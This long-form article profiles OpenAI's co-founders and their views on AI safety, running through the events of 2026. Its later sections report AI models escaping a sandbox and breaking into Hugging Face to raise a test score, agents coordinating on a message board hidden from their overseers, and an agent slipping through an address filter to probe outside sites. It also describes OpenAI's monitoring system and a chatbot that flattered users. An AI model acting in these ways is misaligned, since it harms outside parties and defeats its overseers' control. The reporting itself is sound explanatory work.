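Sutskever had badly misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react to Altman's firing. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Brockman resigned, and Microsoft hired both men to run a new research team. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed their letter. He also posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. He was apologising for the damage to the company,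 and did not withdraw his accusations against Altman. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, and Sutskever lost his board seat. In a later deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and said the board had been inexperienced.

Accounts differ on whether the dispute was about safety. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), the disagreement was ideological: Sutskever wanted to prevent dangerously fast development, and Altman wanted a profit-making company. The directors mentioned neither the pace of development nor profit in their statement. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, released no written report, but it concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, that worries about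 product safety or the pace of development were not the reason, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Safety was still a factor. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, even if they agree with him about everything else. Some reporters also suggested that Sutskever had a personal motive, because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023. Sutskever could have been motivated by both safety and his reduced role.

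Sutskever stayed away from the office after the crisis and announced his resignation in May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Commentators thought it more likely that he had lost faith in OpenAI's commitment to safety. Much of their evidence came from Leike, who resigned within hours and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's complaint is relevant because it concerned work the two had led together, but Sutskever did not repeat it. Sutskever also kept a financial interest in OpenAI's success, and at the 2026 trial he confirmed that he held a stake worth about $7 billion.

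### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders called this plan a "straight shot". By "safe" Sutskever meant something closer to nuclear safety than to the moderation of offensive content. The founders argued that having no products to sell would let them keep safety ahead of capabilities and "scale in peace". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes that phrase as typical of Sutskever in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

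This would understandably attract someone who had just left OpenAI, because a company that sells chatbots has to keep up with its rivals' releases, and safety work can lose out to the next launch. But when a company develops AI privately, outsiders can't test the system, and society gets no time to adjust before a very powerful version appears. SSI had published no research by August 2026, as 机器之心 noted, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety work is ahead.

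Sutskever partly accepted these objections in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said he now cared more about releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people, including those who work on AI, find it hard to imagine a much more powerful system, and showing it to them works better than describing it. Once they could see it, he expected companies to worry more about safety and to cooperate, and governments to get involved. He still saw the appeal of staying out of market competition and kept the straight shot as an option, but he said the release would be gradual even then.

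He also described superintelligence as an extremely good learner, like a gifted 15-year-old who knows little but could pick up any job, whereas most people imagine a system that already knows every job. Copies of it would go out into the economy and learn different work. This makes the original plan harder to defend, because if the system does much of its learning after release, its makers can't complete the safety work beforehand.

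Sutskever told Patel that today's models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. They can beat experts on a test and then fail at a similar, simpler task. He suspects that much of the alignment problem has the same cause, since an AI that learns human values from examples may apply them wrongly in situations the examples didn't cover. If so, research on generalisation would make AI both more capable and safer, which would explain why SSI treats capability and safety as one problem. Better generalisation might not make AI safer, though, because a system could understand human values perfectly and still fail to act on them.

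Sutskever suggested aiming for an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient and could understand others by modelling them on itself, as people seem to do. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, which would make humans a small minority of those it cared about. Sutskever conceded the point and offered the idea only as one candidate. He added that limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

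Since 2023, Sutskever had moved from a plan for supervising superintelligence to a proposal for what it should care about, and from private development towards gradual release. He was still just as sure that superintelligence was coming. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, highlighted his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can do. He made it in a June 2025 speech at the University of Toronto, arguing that the brain is a biological computer and that a digital one should be able to do the same things. He told Patel that an AI that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

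Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, and Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta to buy it. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive that July. A year later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion and supply its next generation of chips, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. The deal should increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up, which is consistent with his remarks to Patel that the field had returned to an "age of research", though now with very large computers.

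In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company would release its first model that month. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while reading a document. Current models keep new information only temporarily. Experts quoted in the article disagreed about whether SSI had made AI any safer. A model that keeps learning would be harder to test, because it could change after testing. Sutskever did not comment on the reports, and there was still no sign of a release by early December. Investors were also reportedly pressing him for progress towards a product, though he had founded SSI to avoid such pressure.

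### John Schulman

Schulman's speciality is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2017 he and four colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation, a method that keeps training stable by limiting how much the system's behaviour can change in one update. It later became central to the training of chatbots. In that training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Schulman led the team that applied the approach to ChatGPT.

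In May 2024, while Schulman was still at OpenAI, Patel asked him what laboratories should do if AGI arrived much earlier than expected, perhaps the following year. Schulman said they might want to slow down training and deployment until they were fairly sure they could handle it safely. He said the main laboratories would have to agree on limits, because otherwise any that held back would fall behind. He thought such an agreement was feasible if only a few organisations were involved, but he didn't say who would enforce it or what evidence would be enough to end the slowdown.

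Schulman took charge of OpenAI's alignment research after Leike left, and moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. Many commentators still counted him among the researchers who left over safety concerns. His denial isn't conclusive, since departing colleagues have reasons to be polite, but no public evidence contradicts it.

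Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. In February 2025 he left for an opportunity he called very compelling, and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company. This move makes it harder to read his career as a search for the most safety-minded employer.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Schulman and two other researchers in September why superintelligence might still not exist by 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, then find after a month or so that it "starts to feel dumb". A model may write far more code than a person without making researchers 100 times more productive, because they still run into tasks where its judgement is poor or it can't check its own work. He wasn't sure how many more times the cycle would repeat.

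Even so, according to 张's account of the same conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer within three or four years. That implies 2029 or 2030. In 2024 he guessed that AI would replace him at his own job in about five years, so his expectations have changed little, although the two milestones aren't identical.

Schulman also said that deciding what people want from AI, which he called the first part of alignment, would remain a human task even if AI did all the technical work. Developers need large teams, he said, because people have to judge how a model should behave in a great many situations. He also worried that many open models train on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude and now write like it. A shared writing style is fairly harmless, but models that copy one another could also share less visible faults.

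### Durk Kingma

Kingma, a Dutch researcher, had co-written two influential papers before joining OpenAI. One introduced the variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed description of data and can use it to generate new examples. The other introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights that became a standard choice for training large models. At OpenAI he led the algorithms team and did basic research on generative models, including Glow, which could produce and edit realistic images of faces.

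Kingma left in 2018 without a public quarrel and worked for Google for the next six years. Nothing suggests that safety had much to do with his departure. In October 2024 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, working mostly from the Netherlands. He wrote that Anthropic's approach to AI development matched his own beliefs, and that he wanted to help develop powerful AI "responsibly" and looked forward to working with former colleagues from OpenAI and Google.

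Kingma's explanation is about why he chose Anthropic six years after leaving OpenAI. Lists of OpenAI's lost founders tend to present it as his reason for leaving, which gets the order of events wrong. The explanation is also too general to show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### Andrej Karpathy

Karpathy was a founding researcher at OpenAI until 2017, when Musk hired him to run AI at Tesla. His team there built the vision system for Tesla's driver-assistance software. He left Tesla in 2022 and returned to OpenAI in early 2023. He set up a small team to work on synthetic data, meaning training text that AI generates, and on midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. He left again in February 2024, three months after Altman's return. People suspected a connection, but he wrote that "nothing happened" and that he was leaving to work on personal projects.

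Karpathy started Eureka Labs, an education company, partly because of the risks of AI. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he worried that people would become passive and lose their abilities as machines did more of the work. He thought better teaching could help them keep up.

In the same interview he said that AGI, which he defined as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. He said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, still lacked too many basic abilities, such as remembering what they had learned. He thought people would most likely lose understanding, and then control, of the world gradually as they handed more of it to AI systems. He did not expect a sudden takeover. Some systems might act against their owners' wishes while others fought them off, and humans could end up with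 little say even if no single AI seized power.

Karpathy's view of the technology changed quickly. In December 2025 he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. On 19 May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. 量子位's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* describes his job as building a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He said the next few years would be especially important for large language models and that he was excited to return to research and development.

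That job is in tension with his warning, because when AI does more of the research behind the next AI, people may understand less of how it works, which is how he thought they would lose control. Karpathy may believe that somebody will automate this research anyway and that it's better to have careful people involved, but he didn't give that as his reason for joining. His best-known comments since then have been about the work and Anthropic's products. In June, for example, he praised Claude Tag, which puts Claude into workplace chats, as the third major redesign of how people use language models. Some followers complained that a man who used to teach people to build models from scratch was now promoting one whose workings are secret.

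In late July Karpathy removed Anthropic from his X profile, and rumours spread that he had resigned. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had posted an open letter supporting freely downloadable models. Some commentators guessed, from the timing alone, that Karpathy objected to Anthropic's absence from the letter. He replied that he hadn't left, and joked that if he ever did, he would at least write ten paragraphs about it. As of early December 2026, there has been no report of his leaving.

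## Altman, Brockman and Zaremba: the founders who stayed longest

Two of the eleven co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, still run OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba worked there until March 2026, when he moved to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Counts of the remaining founders therefore vary between two, for the company alone, and three, with the nonprofit included. The Observer counted four in July 2024, including Schulman, who left the next month.

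### Altman and the changes of legal form

Until 2017, Brockman and Sutskever ran the laboratory while Altman led part-time, checking in about once a week. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the three had an informal agreement under which Altman would step down if the other two asked. Altman left Y Combinator to become full-time chief executive in March 2019, the same month OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

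Under the cap, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The limit was generous, but if OpenAI built AGI and earned trillions from it, most of the money would go to the nonprofit. Altman defended the change by saying that AGI might need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

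In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but lose control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Altman wrote to staff that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. In October 2025 investors received ordinary shares with no cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general and was better for them. The Foundation kept formal control, but if OpenAI became enormously successful, it would probably receive a smaller share of the profits than it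 would have under the cap.

The Foundation's board also has a safety and security committee, which can stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a guest at Altman's 2015 dinner, has joined the board to help with the committee's work. He said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

### Altman's views from 2015 to 2025

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice. In a second part that March, he asked governments to regulate the development of this technology. He proposed that developers regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some point, governments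 could require developers to work on computers cut off from the internet and have a person approve each round of self-improvement.

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and asked for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He wanted independent audits and safety tests, for example of whether a model could copy itself and escape, with lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They suggested that governments might also agree to limit how much the most capable systems improve each year.

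OpenAI asked for much lighter regulation in Europe. In September 2022, it told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to a June 2023 report in TIME. This is compatible with Altman's request for licences, which was mainly about future systems. Still, OpenAI wanted stricter rules for products that did not exist yet than for those it was selling.

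In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that he wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch". According to the Washington Post, he said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. That is hard to reconcile with the licensing requirement he had requested two years earlier. His essays also became calmer. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, he still put solving alignment first, but he spent much more of the essay on how good life with superintelligence could be, and he called society resilient and quick to adapt.

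Altman's main argument for his approach is that AI should be released gradually. He wrote in January 2025 that this was the best way to make it safe, because society could adapt and developers could learn from experience. Gradual release works well for some problems. For example, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT far too flattering that April, users noticed quickly and the company reversed it within days.

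Altman had also argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner might be safer because chips were scarce. If researchers found the key ideas later, when far more hardware was available, capabilities could jump suddenly. This argument has weakened since, partly because Altman himself helped launch Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025.

Critics think that commercial interest changed Altman's view of regulation. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and licences would have been hardest on its challengers. By 2025 it had strong competitors, needed huge investments and was dealing with a White House that disliked AI regulation. The timing fits, but the theory is somewhat hard to disprove because it treats both asking for rules and opposing them as serving OpenAI. Altman also told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so the commercial interest was more the company's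 than his own.

### The pauses of 2026

Altman expressed more worry in public during 2026, starting before OpenAI's accidents that summer. In March he wrote that AI would bring new threats and that no company could deal with them alone, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* (2026). In June he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work fell behind, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By mid-July he, Amodei and Hassabis broadly agreed on regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

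Later that month OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The agents had set up a message board to work together, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

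Altman said on a podcast that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, the day the interview came out, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reported that Altman didn't sign, although OpenAI backed the petition, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to be on both sides of the debate. His position is more consistent than that suggests, because someone who thinks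 society needs time to adapt has a reason to slow down when AI improves too fast.

On 18 August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its first pause had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, called this an indefinite halt, but smaller-scale training was continuing.

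OpenAI also conceded that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that models produce, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, a substantial increase for a company short of chips.

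The pause delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI announced the model on 3 September, 16 days after the post. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back some larger runs for future versions for longer, so the pause delayed later models more than Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but neither was stopping.

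On 12 September Altman publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Eight days later, in another incident at OpenAI, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways.

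In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until 1 October. In August it had described new controls meant to keep risky work off the internet, so the September gap was in the kind of protection it had been strengthening. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Altman had suggested in 2015 that governments impose a similar rule.

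Releasing AI in steps could not have caught either of these incidents, because both happened during training or testing, before the public had the models. OpenAI more or less accepted this limit in August, when it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing.

In September OpenAI proposed technical standards for human oversight of AI systems doing AI research and for reporting safety incidents, and it wants the United States to develop such standards with other countries, according to *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also backs two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits. Altman asked for such audits in 2023, along with a licence that regulators could withdraw, but OpenAI's newer requests don't include the licence.

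The pauses are better evidence of concern than the essays, because OpenAI lost research time during them. But they were short, and by September the heads of several rival laboratories supported a slowdown too. It is still unclear whether Altman would accept a binding rule that hurt OpenAI more than its competitors.

### Greg Brockman

Brockman was chief technology officer until 2022, when he became president, and he chaired the board until November 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman also removed Brockman from the board, but they wanted him to keep his job and report to Murati. Sutskever had given them a document accusing Brockman of bullying, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*. Brockman resigned the day Altman was dismissed and came back with him. He took leave from August to November 2024, which he described as his first real rest since starting OpenAI.

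Brockman has had much more power since the spring of 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and was effectively second in command, went on medical leave in April and became a part-time adviser in July. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brockman took over product strategy, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The Verge reported in August that he was also more involved in daily operations and in scaling up. He is now one of the people who have to accept any product delays caused by safety work.

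Brockman has spoken less about extinction than Altman or Musk, but he has argued for releasing AI gradually. In a TED talk in April 2023, he described the alternative as building a very powerful system in secret, working out how to make it safe, then switching it on and hoping. He called that plan "terrifying" and said he did not know how to carry it out. A year later, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence on a similar plan. After Leike's public complaint in May 2024, Brockman and Altman replied that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model.

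Brockman was the public face of Astra's launch. The next day, Ben Thompson published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), in which the two discussed OpenAI's commitment to alignment and debated whether the company had taken security seriously before the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring gaps that OpenAI admitted in August are strong evidence that it had not done enough.

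Brockman's political donations have attracted more attention than his views on alignment. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on American elections but can't give it to candidates). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backs it. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes its campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. The group has spent tens of millions of dollars, and one of its targets, the New York state legislator Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary.

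Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying for a campaign against Bores, who had sponsored a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A few months later, OpenAI proposed standards for incident reporting. OpenAI said in June 2026 that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. The money was his own, but it is hard to separate a president's politics from his company's. Some employees gave more than $200,000 to a rival group.

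The New York Times reported on 30 September that the Brockmans had paid $25 million and would not give the rest. In June, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction" for them and that he had no plans to donate more at that point. The Hugging Face break-in probably didn't prompt the decision, because he wrote the message before OpenAI disclosed it. He did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. The couple had also given $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC in 2025.

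In July 2026 Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI and far more than the $1 billion he had wondered about in his journal.

### Wojciech Zaremba

Zaremba led OpenAI's robotics team, which trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI closed the team the next year, and he moved to language models. He managed work on the GPT models and on Codex, then a code-writing model that powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. He also started the teams behind ChatGPT's personality and OpenAI's reasoning models, according to *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026).

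In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, and Zaremba spoke publicly for OpenAI. Each company gave the other access to models with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test when they were unsure, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up far more facts. Zaremba told TechCrunch that the right balance on refusals was probably between the two. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, and that o3 behaved better. Zaremba wanted the industry to agree on standards even as companies competed for staff and customers.

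He also said he worried about people whose mental health suffered because chatbots flattered them. He said it would be a "dystopian future" if AI solved very hard scientific problems while harming its users in this way. In these remarks he was worried about ordinary users, although he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

In March 2026 Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba would become the Foundation's head of AI resilience. He directs grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. On 1 June Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle", because society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. His programme was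 then finalising more than $130 million in grants.

Zaremba mainly compares AI to fire and electricity, which societies made safer over time with building codes, fire departments and testing laboratories. "There is no way to align fire", he told Heath. The comparison works for job losses and misuse, which would remain problems even if every model did exactly what its developer wanted. It works less well for loss of control, because fire has no goals and doesn't try to get around safety measures, and cities could rebuild after they burned. In his essay, he includes the danger that models could break out, deceive people and pursue goals nobody gave them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the following month.

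Zaremba wants independent institutions to test AI models, partly because he thinks companies should not be the only ones checking their own work. But he funds testers through the OpenAI Foundation, which holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares. The testers may have to publish findings that lower the value of those shares and leave the Foundation with less to give.
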